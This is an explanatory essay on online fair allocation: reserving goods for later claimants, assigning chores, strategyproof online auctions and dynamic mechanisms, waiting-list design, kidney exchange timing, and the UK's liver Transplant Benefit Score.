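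Chawla and colleagues rely on random draws for their guarantee, a probability of at least 0.4 that everyone gets at least one twenty-fourth of their maximin share. A simple lottery for each good would not be enough. If each claimant got each good with a probability of about 1/n, someone who wanted only a few goods could easily end up with none, and in a large group this would almost certainly happen to somebody. The method therefore draws from batches:

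1. If any single remaining good is worth at least a twenty-fourth of the claimant's maximin share, the claimant takes their favourite good and leaves. The allocator then lowers n by one.
2. Otherwise, the claimant picks out the 4n remaining goods that would add most to what they have. The allocator gives them one of these at random and keeps the rest for later claimants.
3. The claimant makes up another batch of 4n from the goods they have not yet considered, and this continues until fewer than 4n remain.

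In the random draws, each good has at most a 1/(4n) chance of going to any particular claimant. If nobody takes a single good under the first step, every good therefore has at least a 3/4 chance of remaining when the last claimant arrives. Each claimant values whatever they draw from one batch at least as much as anything in the next, so when values are additive, their draws are worth at least 1/(4n) of the total value of everything after the first batch. The first batch can't contain a good the claimant values very highly, because they would have taken it under the first step.

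A claimant who takes a single valuable good does little harm to those who come later. This reduces at most one of the n bundles into which a later claimant might have divided the stock, and there is one fewer claimant to serve.

### The last in line carry the risk

The overall probability of 0.4 does not show how much the risk differs between early and late claimants. The proof limits the risk of falling short to at most 37 per cent for the last claimant, 13 per cent for the one before, 5 per cent for the third from last and about one in 23,000 for the tenth from last. The true risks may be much lower than these upper limits, but nearly all of the possible failure falls on the people the reserve was meant to protect.

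Chawla and colleagues offer a way to spread the risk. Before allocation begins, the allocator picks about 2 ln n of the n claimants at random and gives them nothing. With 1,000 claimants, this means turning away 14 people. The probability that the other 986 all get their twenty-fourth is then at least 99.9 per cent, and before the draw each person's total risk of missing out is at most 1.5 per cent. Arriving late is no longer a significant disadvantage. But the method guarantees that some people get nothing, which is hard to defend at a disaster-relief centre even if everybody had the same chance.

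Every method carries some risk. Suppose there are 100 claimants and 200 goods. The first claimant wants all 200 goods, so their maximin share is two, while the other 99 want only the same 100 goods. If the first claimant gets two goods, the chance that both come from those 100 is about one in four, leaving only 98 of them for the other 99 claimants. Promising less reduces the risk quickly. To promise everyone a fraction c of their maximin share, an allocator must accept a probability of failure of at least c²/5.

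*Randomized Algorithm for MMS Allocation of Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that the probability of failure can be kept within a constant multiple of this when the values of goods add up. Its method gives everyone a fraction x of their maximin share with a probability of at least 1 − 85x², for any x up to one fifteenth. That probability is at least 62 per cent at one fifteenth, and at least 85 per cent at one twenty-fourth, the fraction Chawla and colleagues guarantee. The constants in the two formulas still differ widely, so better methods may exist.

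The result of Chawla and colleagues also covers preferences under which a good may be worth less to someone who already has more. Reserves work much less well for broader kinds of preferences. For example, a cook who will make only one of many recipes might value a bundle by the most ingredients it contains for any single recipe, so one ingredient from each recipe would be almost worthless. For a class of preferences that includes such cases, Chawla and colleagues prove that no method can promise more than 2/log log n of the maximin share with any fixed probability of success, a limit they found with significant help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. This fraction falls towards zero as the group size n grows, though very slowly.

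### When the allocator knows the possible types

An allocator may know what kinds of people could come without knowing who will. Requests to a relief centre, for example, might come from a few groups, such as households with infants or people who need a particular medicine. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that there are k such types and that the allocator knows exactly what each would value. They guarantee each person 1/k of their maximin share, in whatever order the types arrive. This guarantee does not depend on chance, and for fewer than 24 types it is larger than the one Chawla and colleagues give.

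The allocator builds its reserve as claimants arrive. For each type, it keeps a list of bundles that are each worth at least 1/k of that type's maximin share. One bundle may appear on several lists. Once a list has as many bundles as there are claimants still to come, that type is safe, because each new arrival removes at most one bundle from the list and reduces the number still to come by one. If the list for a claimant's type is empty, the allocator starts filling a new bundle from the unassigned goods. If the bundle becomes good enough for another type that isn't yet safe before it is good enough for the claimant, the allocator adds it to that type's list and starts a new one.

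With 100 types, this guarantees only a hundredth of the maximin share. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than 2/(√k − 2) of it, which is a quarter for 100 types, so a better method may exist.

Claimants get much closer to a full share if they arrive in random order. If each claimant's type is drawn independently from the same distribution, the allocator can set aside bundles for the expected number of each type, plus a margin, and with high probability everyone gets nearly half of their maximin share. The allocator doesn't need to know the distribution in advance. It can divide the goods at random into two baskets, serve the first arrivals from one while counting their types, and use the counts to plan the bundles in the other.

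These results require large groups in which no type is rare. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example that 59 claimants are enough to guarantee a third of the maximin share, if every type has a probability of at least k/n^0.2, where k is the number of types and n the number of claimants. But the rarer of two types can't have a probability above one half, so this condition requires at least 1,024 claimants with two types, and more than 59,000 with three. A small relief centre therefore could not rely on this version of the guarantee.

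### Chores for whoever comes last

The problem reverses when an organiser is allocating tasks instead of resources. If volunteers arrive one at a time and every job has to be done, the last to arrive must do whatever the others leave. Holding tasks back therefore hurts latecomers, and the organiser protects them by giving early volunteers more to do.

A volunteer's maximin share of chores is the burden of the heaviest bundle when they divide all the chores as evenly as they can into n bundles, where n is the number of volunteers. A fair allocation should give nobody a burden much larger than this. Nobody's burden can exceed n times their maximin share, since that is at least the burden of doing every chore. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *MMS Allocation for Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* that, without information about the volunteers, no deterministic method can guarantee a lower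 limit when there are enough chores.

If two volunteers split 100 chores and the first dislikes them all equally, a fair load for the first is 50. If the first leaves two or more, the second may dislike exactly two of those and not mind any of the other chores. A fair load for the second would then be one disliked chore, but they have to do both. The first can prevent this only by taking 99 or 100 chores, about twice their own fair load.

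Randomness makes a larger difference for chores than for goods. In the method of Li, Wang and Wu, each volunteer takes all the remaining chores they don't mind and a random selection of those they do. When volunteers either mind a chore or don't, the early ones take about their fair load of disliked chores and later ones take about 1.5 times that. The organiser randomly chooses beforehand when to switch to the larger load, so that no order of arrivals fixed in advance can exploit the timing. As the group grows, the expected load of the worst-off volunteer approaches 1.5 times their own fair load, which is the lowest ratio any method can achieve.

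If chores vary more widely in how burdensome they are, a related method keeps everyone to at most about twice their fair load, with a probability that approaches certainty as the group grows. No method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximin share of goods as reliably, because being one good short leaves somebody with nothing, while one extra chore means that somebody does two where one would have been fair.

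### When nobody knows how many will come

All these methods assume that the allocator knows n. That is reasonable for professors who paid for a cluster or an organiser who has signed up a fixed number of volunteers. It is much less reasonable for a food pantry or relief centre, where not knowing how many people will come is often the main reason to keep a reserve.

An operator who misjudges how many users will come may leave resources unused or run out. If the operator plans for 100 users and releases a hundredth of the cluster at each arrival, but only 60 come, 40 per cent of every resource is never released. If 101 come, there may be nothing left for the last one.

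If there is no limit on how many families may arrive, a storekeeper can't guarantee each one even a small fixed fraction σ of an even split. The t-th family to arrive must get at least σ/t of the rice, so the shares add up to at least σ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). The sum in parentheses, which the method of Vardi and colleagues also relies on, grows without limit, so the rice eventually runs out.

The storekeeper can serve an unlimited line by promising each later family a smaller fraction of an even split. *MMS Allocation for Chores with Online Agent Arrivals* contains a similar calculation for an organiser who doesn't know how many types of volunteer there are. An organiser who knows there are k types can keep everyone's load within k times their maximin share. Without that knowledge, Li, Lin and colleagues can only guarantee a load within slightly more than k log k times that share, and they prove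 that no deterministic method can achieve k log k. The reason is again that a sum must stay finite. By the same mathematics, the storekeeper can give family number t a fraction of an even split that falls slightly faster than 1/log t, and some rice will be left whenever the arrivals stop.

In the reverse problem, the group is fixed and the goods arrive one at a time. There too, a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing how many goods will arrive must hold whenever they stop arriving, as *Online Fair Division with Budget Constraints* (2026) specifies.

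Overestimating the number of claimants is more dangerous when goods are indivisible. If 100 claimants all want the same 100 goods, each has a maximin share of one good. An allocator who plans for 101 claimants must divide the goods into 101 bundles, at least one of which will be empty. The maximin share then drops to zero, as Kulkarni and colleagues point out, so promising claimants any fraction of it guarantees them nothing.

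When goods are plentiful, however, an overestimate can be useful. Chawla and colleagues consider an allocator who expects 100 claimants but runs the method as if there were 110. The ten imaginary claimants take the last places in line, where most of the risk lies. The method then aims to give every real claimant a twenty-fourth of the adjusted maximin share, based on 110 bundles, and the probability that it succeeds for all of them rises from about 42 per cent to more than 99. The same plan works if fewer than 100 people come, so the allocator needs only an upper limit on the number of claimants. But a relief centre that has never served the area has little basis for choosing that limit.

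## Giving resources to whoever values them most

A reserve based only on how many people are coming may hold back a machine for someone who would barely use it, while someone already present badly needs it. The third view compares how much each claimant would gain. An hour on a telescope does more good for an astronomer who has one night to observe a comet than for one who can observe their star all year. An allocator who wants to do the most good should give the hour to the astronomer observing the comet, even if the other applied first.

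The allocator usually can't see how much each claimant would gain from a resource, and asking doesn't help, because claimants can exaggerate without consequence. Prices discourage exaggeration because claimants have to pay for what they choose. In *Pricing Online Decisions*, Cohen, Eden and colleagues (2015) point out that a supermarket can observe what people buy but can hardly ask them about their preferences. Their allocator posts a price for each option before the next claimant arrives, and the claimant then chooses. If parking is free, for example, every driver takes the available space nearest their destination, and the total distance between spaces and destinations can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of spaces. Suitable prices reduce this to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest distances.

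Cohen and colleagues assume that drivers can't choose when to arrive. Claimants who can wait can also cheat by timing their purchases.

### Hiding until the price falls

Online mechanism design is the study of allocation rules for claimants who come and go and may lie about when they do. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) describes each claimant by three private facts: when they arrive, when they leave, and how much they would pay for one item at any time in between. A claimant's benefit is this value minus what they actually pay.

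Suppose a shared machine can run one job an hour, and three people each have one job. Nadia arrives in hour 1 and leaves after hour 2, and having her job run is worth 100 dollars to her. Omar is there for the same two hours, and having his job run is worth 80 dollars to him. Petra is there only for hour 2, and having her job run is worth 60 dollars to her. Parkes uses the same numbers in an example about ice cream that melts if nobody buys it.

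The obvious method is to hold a second-price auction every hour, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone takes part in a single auction, nobody can gain by lying, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price. But in a series of auctions, bidders can gain by lying. If Nadia, Omar and Petra are all honest, Nadia wins the first hour for 80 dollars and Omar wins the second for 60. But Nadia can pretend to arrive in hour 2. Omar then has no rival in hour 1 and pays nothing, and Nadia outbids Petra in hour 2 and pays 60. Nadia could also arrive on time and bid 61, so that Omar wins the first hour and she wins the second for 60.

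Nadia and Omar both still get their hour, so only the seller loses. But hiding can also waste resources. If someone who valued an hour at 120 dollars arrived in hour 2, Nadia would not get an hour, and the two jobs that ran would be worth 200 dollars instead of 220.

Parkes fixes the auction by changing only the payments. The highest bidder still wins each hour, but every winner pays their critical value, which is the lowest value they could have reported and still won at some point during their stay. The allocator collects this payment when they leave. Nadia would have won the second hour with any bid above 60, so she pays 60, and so does Omar. Nadia now gains nothing by hiding, because she already pays the lowest price she could have got by waiting.

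### Which rules can be made honest?

Critical-value payments work only if the allocation rule is monotone. A rule is monotone if a claimant who wins with one report would still win after reporting a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure, with everyone else's reports unchanged. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005) prove in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* that payments can make a rule strategyproof if and only if it is monotone.

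Each winner pays their critical value, the lowest value they could report and still win. Under a monotone rule, this price doesn't depend on the value a claimant reports, and reporting a shorter stay can't lower it. A claimant who loses after reporting truthfully could therefore win only by paying more than the item is worth to them.

The argument assumes that nobody can claim to have arrived earlier than they did, because reporting a longer stay could lower the price. In one of Parkes's examples, the critical value is 30 for someone present only in the second period and 20 for someone present in both. A claimant who arrives in the second period and values the item at 28 should lose, but would win and pay 20 if they could backdate their arrival. The assumption is reasonable when people first learn of their need, or of the auction, on arrival, but less so if they can register before they need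 anything.

The hourly auction must also stop people from claiming that they will leave later than they will. A café selling wireless access could require customers to stay for the whole period they reported. A computing centre could run a job early but withhold the results until the reported departure time. Without a check like these, no deterministic strategyproof auction can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total value.

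Monotonicity favours people who can wait. If two claimants value an item equally, the one with more time has more chances to win it and never faces a higher price. That may be acceptable for computer jobs, but it is harder to defend if some people have to leave early to work a shift or collect a child.

### Guarantees without a forecast

Researchers measure such auctions by their competitive ratio, which compares the total value an auction achieves with what a planner who knew every arrival in advance could have achieved. The hourly auction always achieves at least half of the planner's total. If the planner serves someone the auction leaves out, that person was present at the hour the planner gave them, and the auction gave that hour to someone who valued it at least as much. For each winner, the planner therefore serves at most two people, the winner and one person they displaced, and neither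 valued an hour more than the winner did.

The auction can come close to this limit. Suppose two claimants each need one hour. The first is present for hours 1 and 2 and values an hour at 100, while the second is present only for hour 1 and values it at 99. The first wins hour 1, the second leaves, and nobody uses hour 2. The total value is 100, but giving hour 1 to the second claimant and hour 2 to the first would have achieved 199.

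Serving the person in a hurry first would solve this case, but it would also encourage everyone to claim to be in a hurry. Suppose that two people can both wait until hour 2, when somebody with an enormously valuable job will arrive, and the allocator can serve only one of the two. If the rule always favours people who must leave after hour 1, the person who would otherwise lose can win by pretending to have to leave then. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof auction, meaning one in which nobody can gain by lying, can guarantee more than half of the highest possible total value. According to Parkes, an allocator who could trust everyone's reports could guarantee about 62 per cent, so the need to keep claimants honest lowers the guarantee.

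A single lasting item, such as a flat, requires a different method, because the allocator has only one chance to allocate it well. This resembles the "secretary problem", in which an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent (1/e), then hire the next applicant who is better than all those before. With many applicants, this finds the best one about 37 per cent of the time.

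An auction could use the early bids in the same way to set a price, but this too gives people a reason to delay bidding. In another of Parkes's examples, six people will come for one item. The first four arrive in periods 1, 3, 4 and 6, value it at 6, 2, 4 and 8, and stay until at least period 7. The allocator watches the first two bids, sets a price of 6 and sells to the fourth person. But if the first person waits until period 5 to bid, the allocator sees bids of 2 and 4 first and sets a price of 4, so the first person can buy the item.

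The repaired version gives those early bidders a chance. Once the allocator has seen enough bids, it offers the item to the highest bidder so far at the price of the second-highest bid. If that bidder has left, it sells to the next person willing to match the highest bid. The first person now has no reason to hide and gets the item for 2, although the fourth person valued it more. If values are assigned to claimants at random, the winner's value is on average at least about 37 per cent of the highest.

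No method can guarantee a higher percentage, even if everyone is honest, because each claimant might leave before the next arrives. The allocator can do much better when claimants stay longer. *The Secretary Returns* (Vardi, 2014) considers people who arrive and leave at random times. The allocator waits until enough people have come, then picks the best so far just before that person leaves. When many people come, this finds the best claimant about 77 per cent of the time. An allocator who does not know how many people will come can skip the wait and still succeed at least two thirds of the time.

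### Adding a prediction

Past data may allow a machine-learning model to predict how high the bids will go. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, study how far an auction for a single item should rely on such a prediction. Their method uses a number α between 0 and 1, where a higher α means more trust. With 100 claimants and α = 1/2, the auction has three phases:

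1. The allocator observes bids until 25 people have left.
2. It offers the item to anyone whose value is at least as high as the prediction, until another 50 have left.
3. If the item is still available, it offers it at the highest value seen in the first two phases.

If the prediction of the highest value is correct, expected revenue is at least a fraction α of that value. However wrong the prediction is, expected revenue is at least (1 − α²)/4 of the second-highest value. Setting α to 1/2 guarantees 50 per cent of the highest value if the prediction is right and about 19 per cent of the second-highest if it is wrong. Ignoring the prediction guarantees 25 per cent of the second-highest. Trusting the prediction completely is risky because a prediction even slightly too high leaves the item unsold. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no auction in a broad family offers a better trade-off.

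The case for using a prediction is weaker if the allocator wants to do good instead of raise money. The same two fractions then apply to the winner's value as a share of the highest value. With α = 1/2, the guarantee is 50 per cent if the prediction is right and 19 per cent if it is wrong, but the auction without predictions already guarantees about 37 per cent.

### Charging claimants for the cost to others

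An allocator with a full probabilistic forecast, covering who may come and what they may want, can aim for the highest expected total value. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, show how to keep claimants honest in this case. Each claimant pays for the loss their presence causes to everyone else, including people who may arrive later. In each period, claimant i pays

pᵢ = [V₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − V₋ᵢ(a)] + δ · [W₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a)].

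Here a is the best allocation for this period, and a₋ᵢ would be the best allocation if claimant i did not exist. V₋ᵢ is the value the others get from an allocation now, and W₋ᵢ is the most they can then expect from the next period onwards. The discount factor δ is below 1 because later benefits count for slightly less.

Suppose that Nadia and Omar are present in hour 1, that there is a 50 per cent chance that Petra will come in hour 2, and that δ is 0.9. The best plan is to serve Nadia first and Omar second. Without Nadia, Omar would get 80 dollars' worth of benefit immediately, and the second hour would be worth 30 on average, because Petra might come. With Nadia there, the others get nothing in the first hour and 80 in the second. Nadia therefore pays

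(80 − 0) + 0.9 × (30 − 80) = 35 dollars.

Of this, 8 dollars cover Omar's cost of waiting an hour, and 27 dollars cover Petra's expected loss. In hour 2, Omar pays 60 dollars if Petra has arrived and nothing otherwise.

After these payments, each claimant's expected benefit equals the amount their presence adds to the total. Nadia's presence raises the total by 65, from 107 to 172, and her benefit is also 100 − 35 = 65. She can't do better by lying, because the outcome that is best for her also makes the total as large as possible. Bergemann and Välimäki also show that nobody ever does better by dropping out.

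This mechanism can hold an item back when waiting is worthwhile. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) gives an example. Rosa values an item at 60 dollars, today or tomorrow. Sam will find out tomorrow whether he needs it, and has an even chance of valuing it at 100 or at nothing. Giving it to Rosa today yields 60, and giving it to Sam today yields 50 on average. Waiting yields 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 60) = 72, where 0.9 discounts tomorrow's value, so the allocator waits. Both claimants pay for the delay, even though neither has received anything. Sam pays 6 dollars because Rosa would have the item today if he weren't there, and Rosa pays 5 because Sam would have it today if she weren't.

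Unlike in the hourly auction, honesty is the best policy here only if the other claimants are honest too and everyone agrees on the forecast. Parkes warns that in a similar mechanism, someone who thinks the allocator's forecast is wrong may gain by lying. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* notes that if claimants rule out every strategy that can never beat some alternative and sometimes does worse, the only stable outcomes left may be inefficient.

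The payments are never negative, so the allocator makes money or breaks even. This is a drawback for a group that only wants to share its own machine. Dividing the money among the members would give each a reason to lie so that the others pay more. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) instead have the claimants pay one another. When a claimant's report changes the others' expected future value, the claimant receives the amount of any increase from another claimant, or pays that claimant the amount of any decrease. Before the report, the expected payment is zero, so the other claimant can't gain by manipulating it. The budget balances in every period, but some people may prefer not to take part.

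Another option is to accept a small surplus. The mechanism in *Efficient sequential assignment with incomplete information* (Gershkov and Moldovanu, 2010) returns payments to claimants without ever running a deficit or leaving anyone worse off for joining. The remaining surplus shrinks towards zero in large problems.

### Bids also depend on wealth

All these results measure value in money and count a dollar as equally important to everyone. A rich person may bid 100 dollars for an item that spares them a minor inconvenience, while a poor person who urgently needs it bids 60. An auction that gives the item to the rich person maximises total value measured in dollars, but it doesn't do the most good. This undermines the main argument for this view wherever claimants differ greatly in wealth. The objection has less force when the bidders are departments of one company spending its money.

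An allocator can correct for wealth by giving poorer claimants' bids more weight. If a poor claimant's dollars count double, a bid of 60 counts as 120 and beats the rich person's 100. The critical value is then 50 dollars, and the auction remains strategyproof. But the allocator has to know who is poor, which gives people a reason to understate their income. It must also decide how much more a poor person's dollar should count, which auction theory doesn't determine.

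An allocator doesn't need to know anyone's income if it gives everyone an equal budget of tokens that can be spent only on the resource, as some computing clusters do with credits. With a fixed group and a single round of trading, this equal-budget market divides goods efficiently and without envy. It works less well when people come and go. If every newcomer brings 100 new tokens and the supply of the resource stays fixed, prices rise and earlier claimants' savings lose value. Leftover tokens are also worthless to someone about to leave, so two people in their last hour may both bid everything they have, even if one needs the machine far more. The allocator then can't tell from their bids who values it most.

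Future shares can also take the place of money. In *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), Guo and Hörner design a rule under which what a claimant says today affects what they get later, so exaggerating now can reduce their later share. They find that efficiency falls over time, which doesn't happen when claimants can pay, and that a claimant may end up permanently deprived or permanently well supplied. The method also does little to deter exaggeration by people who won't be there later, such as a family that visits a relief centre once, because they have no future share to lose.

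### People who cannot bid yet

Someone who has not arrived can't bid, so the allocator has to forecast what they would bid. Sam could tell the allocator how likely he was to need the item, but if he were a stranger who might turn up tomorrow, nobody could correct a mistaken estimate. An allocator who put the chance at 10 per cent instead of 50 would expect a benefit of only $57.60 from waiting, and would give Rosa the item today.

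Learning from the people who are already present may improve the forecast, but it can also give them a reason to lie. In an example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, Tara wants an item and must leave today, while tomorrow's claimant will value it at either 100 dollars or nothing. High demand today suggests high demand tomorrow. If Tara values the item at less than 50 dollars, there is a one-third chance that tomorrow's claimant will want it, so keeping it is worth about 33 dollars. Otherwise the chance is two thirds, and keeping it is worth about 67 dollars. The allocator should therefore give Tara the item if she values it at 45 dollars but keep it if she values it at 55. If her value is 55, she will say it is 45 to get the item.

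No price that Tara pays today can prevent this. The allocator could instead charge her tomorrow, once it knows what the next claimant would have paid. If she valued the item at 55, she would expect to pay 67 and decline it, while if she valued it at 45, she would expect to pay 33 and accept. This works only if the allocator can still collect from people who have left. Gershkov and Moldovanu (2009), in *Learning about the Future and Dynamic Efficiency*, show that the problem is general. An allocator who knows how values are distributed can achieve the efficient allocation, but one who has to learn the distribution from the bids may not be able to.

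Even a perfect forecast protects only the total value, not the people who arrive late. Nadia paid 35 dollars, including 27 for the harm she might do to Petra, but Petra never receives that money. If Petra comes, Omar outbids her and she leaves with nothing. The allocator could compensate those who lose, but then people who didn't need the machine would have a reason to turn up and bid for it, perhaps under several names.

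## Serving people by waiting time, need or expected benefit

A waiting list needs no bids and no forecast of what anyone would pay. People can understand it immediately, and they gain nothing by exaggerating how much they want the item. It also ranks people by how long they have waited instead of how much they can pay, so a poor family that could never outbid a rich one for a flat can still get one by waiting three years, just as the rich family can.

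Serving people in order of arrival also makes their waits as equal as possible. Suppose three patients reach a clinic at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, and the doctor can see them at noon, one and two. If the doctor sees them in order of arrival, each waits three hours. In reverse order, the average wait is still three hours, but the individual waits are five hours, three hours and one. A queue also prevents newcomers from delaying anyone who arrived before them.

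However, waiting burdens some people more than others. An afternoon in line may cost an hourly worker half a day's pay and a salaried worker nothing. The time spent waiting also benefits nobody, whereas the money from an auction can be put to use. The solidarity argument against rewarding early arrival applies to queues as well, since people rarely choose when they fall ill.

### Need and benefit as rivals to waiting time

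Suppose a liver becomes available, and doctors estimate how long each of three patients would live with and without it, counting only the next five years. Uma would live for six months without a transplant and 18 months with one. Victor, who is 65, would live for 2 years without one and 4.5 years with one. Wendy, who is 30, would live for 4 years without one and 4.9 years with one. A queue gives the liver to Wendy, who has waited longest. A rule based on need gives it to Uma, who would die soonest without it. A rule based on expected benefit gives it to Victor, who would gain 2.5 years, compared with 1 year for Uma and 0.9 years for Wendy.

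The argument for allocating by need is that Uma can't wait for another liver, while Victor and Wendy can. If livers arrive often enough, treating the most urgent patient first may save all three. If they don't, doctors following this rule will keep giving livers to patients who benefit little from them. Allocating by expected benefit avoids this, but it depends on two predictions for every patient and on how far ahead the doctors look.

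Rules based on need or expected benefit let newcomers overtake people who have waited for years. For example, suppose six urgent and four stable patients join a waiting list each month, but only nine livers become available. A rule based on need serves all six urgent patients and leaves three livers for the four stable ones. The monthly shortage of one liver falls entirely on stable patients, who wait longer and longer until some become urgent, die or leave the list. A queue spreads the same shortage over both groups, so some urgent patients die before their turn.

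### Why people turn down offers

People on a waiting list can usually decline an offer and wait for a better one, and the rules of the queue affect how often they do. Jacob Leshno's *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (2022) studies lists that are never empty, like those for public housing in many cities. In its model, one item arrives per period, and each period of waiting is equally bad for everyone. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) restates the model and points out that every allocation then reduces the total harm from waiting by the same amount, because one person leaves the list no matter who receives the item, so the allocator can improve only the match between people and items.

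Suppose one flat becomes free each week, equally likely to be in the north or south of a city, and half the applicants prefer each area. Everyone would wait up to nine weeks for their preferred area before accepting the other. When a northern flat comes up, the allocator offers it to the person at the top of the main list. If that person prefers the south, they can decline and join a separate queue whose members get first claim on southern flats.

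If the side queue is first come, first served, the person in place k waits 2k weeks on average. The fourth person expects to wait eight weeks and joins, but a fifth would expect ten and takes the northern flat instead. When a side queue can hold at most K people, the fraction of flats that go to someone who wanted the other side is

1 / (2(K + 1)).

With K = 4, one flat in ten goes to the wrong person.

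Leshno proposes evening out the expected waits. People who join a side queue wait K + 1 weeks on average. If everyone expected this average wait, however many people were ahead of them, up to eight would join and only one flat in 18 would go to the wrong person. Leshno favours a simpler rule, which gives each flat to a random member of the side queue. Under this rule, up to six people join in this example, the last expecting to wait just under nine weeks, and one flat in 14 goes to the wrong person.

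With random order, some people see later arrivals served first. *Optimal Queue Design* proposes keeping first come, first served and telling people only whether they should join, not their place in the queue. Anyone who doesn't know how many people are ahead can expect only the average wait, so eight people would join here too. But this gives up the transparency that makes queues attractive.

Kidneys from deceased donors raise a further problem, because they spoil. Patients near the top of a list have good reason to refuse a poor kidney, since a better one should reach them soon. The kidney then passes down the list and may be unusable by the time somebody accepts it.

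In *Equilibrium Allocations Under Alternative Waitlist Designs*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021) used administrative records of kidney offers in the New York City area to estimate patients' preferences. In their model, a patient accepts a kidney if it is worth more to them than the chance of a better one later, so each decision is evidence of their preferences. They found that some types of kidney appeal to everyone, but that the value of a given kidney also varies a great deal from patient to patient.

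They then simulated other rules, letting patients change which kidneys they would accept. Past reforms to the kidney list had mostly moved kidneys from some patients to others, while overall welfare and the rate of discarded organs stayed about the same as under first come, first served. A rule that Agarwal and colleagues designed would improve patients' welfare as much as an 18.2 per cent increase in donors. The simulation assumes that patients, and the doctors who advise them, would respond to a new rule as the model predicts. Even if the true gain were half as large, it would be hard to achieve by recruiting donors.

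### Matching now or waiting for more arrivals

In kidney exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Each patient–donor pair both needs a kidney and offers one, so the allocator can delay a match in case a better use for the donor's kidney appears.

Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan (2014), in *Dynamic Matching Market Design*, study how long the allocator should wait before matching pairs. In their model, m pairs arrive per unit of time, and any two are compatible with probability d/m. Each pair can stay for one unit of time on average. When its time runs out, it leaves unmatched unless the allocator can match it immediately. The loss is the fraction of pairs that leave without a match.

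A "greedy" policy matches each newcomer immediately if it can. A "patient" policy waits until a pair is about to leave and then looks for a partner. In a large market where d is at least 2, the two bounds are

loss without knowing who is about to leave ≥ 1/(2d + 1)

loss under the patient policy ≤ ½ · e^(−d/2).

If d is 10, any policy without this knowledge loses at least 4.8 per cent of the pairs, and the greedy policy loses about 6.3 per cent. The patient policy loses at most 0.34 per cent.

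The difference comes from who is left in the pool. The greedy policy matches compatible pairs immediately, so no two pairs still waiting are compatible. When one of them has to leave, the allocator has no partner to offer it. Under the patient policy, about m/2 pairs are waiting at any time, and the chance that none of them suits a departing pair is only about e^(−d/2).

A large pool is useful only if the allocator knows which pairs are about to leave. Otherwise pairs leave before it can match them, and a larger pool loses more of them. Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan find that even short notice of departures brings large gains. If pairs are patient enough, the allocator can get this information without payments by asking them to report when they are about to leave. It tries to match each pair when the pair reports, and never offers that pair another match if the attempt fails. A pair that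 falsely reports that it is leaving therefore gives up its later chances.

The patient policy makes pairs wait longer, which the loss figures don't measure. If d is 10 and pairs can stay for a year on average, they spend about six months in the pool under the patient policy and about three weeks under the greedy policy. For someone on dialysis, six months may be a long time to wait for a better chance of a match.

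The model also treats every pair as equally easy to match. *On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that when the allocator arranges only two-way swaps, the arrival of more hard-to-match pairs can make things worse for other hard-to-match pairs, because they all compete for the same easy-to-match partners. Countries that merge their exchange programmes could therefore harm some patients even while total transplants rise.

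### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

A liver from a deceased donor can't be kept until a better-suited patient arrives, but how long each patient can survive without a transplant still matters. Until 2018, the United Kingdom offered these livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this system, which ranks most patients by expected benefit.

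The ranking uses a number called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines it as

benefit score = M2 − M1.

M1 is a patient's estimated survival over the next five years if they stay on the list, and M2 is their estimated survival over five years with this donor's liver. Ranking patients by M1 alone would put the neediest first, and ranking them by M2 alone would favour those expected to do best after surgery. Allen and colleagues built both models from national registry data and simulated all three rankings on patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

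The score applies only to livers from donors who died after their brains stopped working, while livers from donors whose hearts stopped still go to individual centres. The most urgent cases come first and are not ranked by the score. The scheme also sets aside about one liver in ten, chosen at random, for patients with "variant syndromes", which can make life unbearable without making death likely soon. In the testimonials that accompany PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), one former patient described an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible.

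The scheme was meant to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the list. The results up to September 2025, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, are mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adult non-emergency patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the annual figure has varied from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

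These figures compare people who joined the list in different years, so they show whether later patients fared better or worse than earlier ones, but not how much of the difference the score caused. The pandemic interrupted the scheme for more than three months in 2020, and the supply of organs has also changed. Of the patients who joined in 2023/24, 61 per cent received a transplant within a year, compared with 74 per cent in the best year. Falling donation may explain part of that gap. NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of families now consent to donation, down from 68 per cent before the pandemic.

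Turning down offers is common here too. The typical patient who received offers by name had two, but 69 patients had at least 11, and one had 34. A further 2,006 livers went to a fast-track process after everyone at the earlier stages declined them, and surgeons transplanted 777 of these. Some of the rest may have been unsuitable for anyone, rather than wasted.

### Older patients moved ahead

The main controversy is about age. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found that allocation shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures are consistent with a shift. The median age of adults joining the list stayed close to 55, but the age mix of patients who received livers under the scheme changed significantly.

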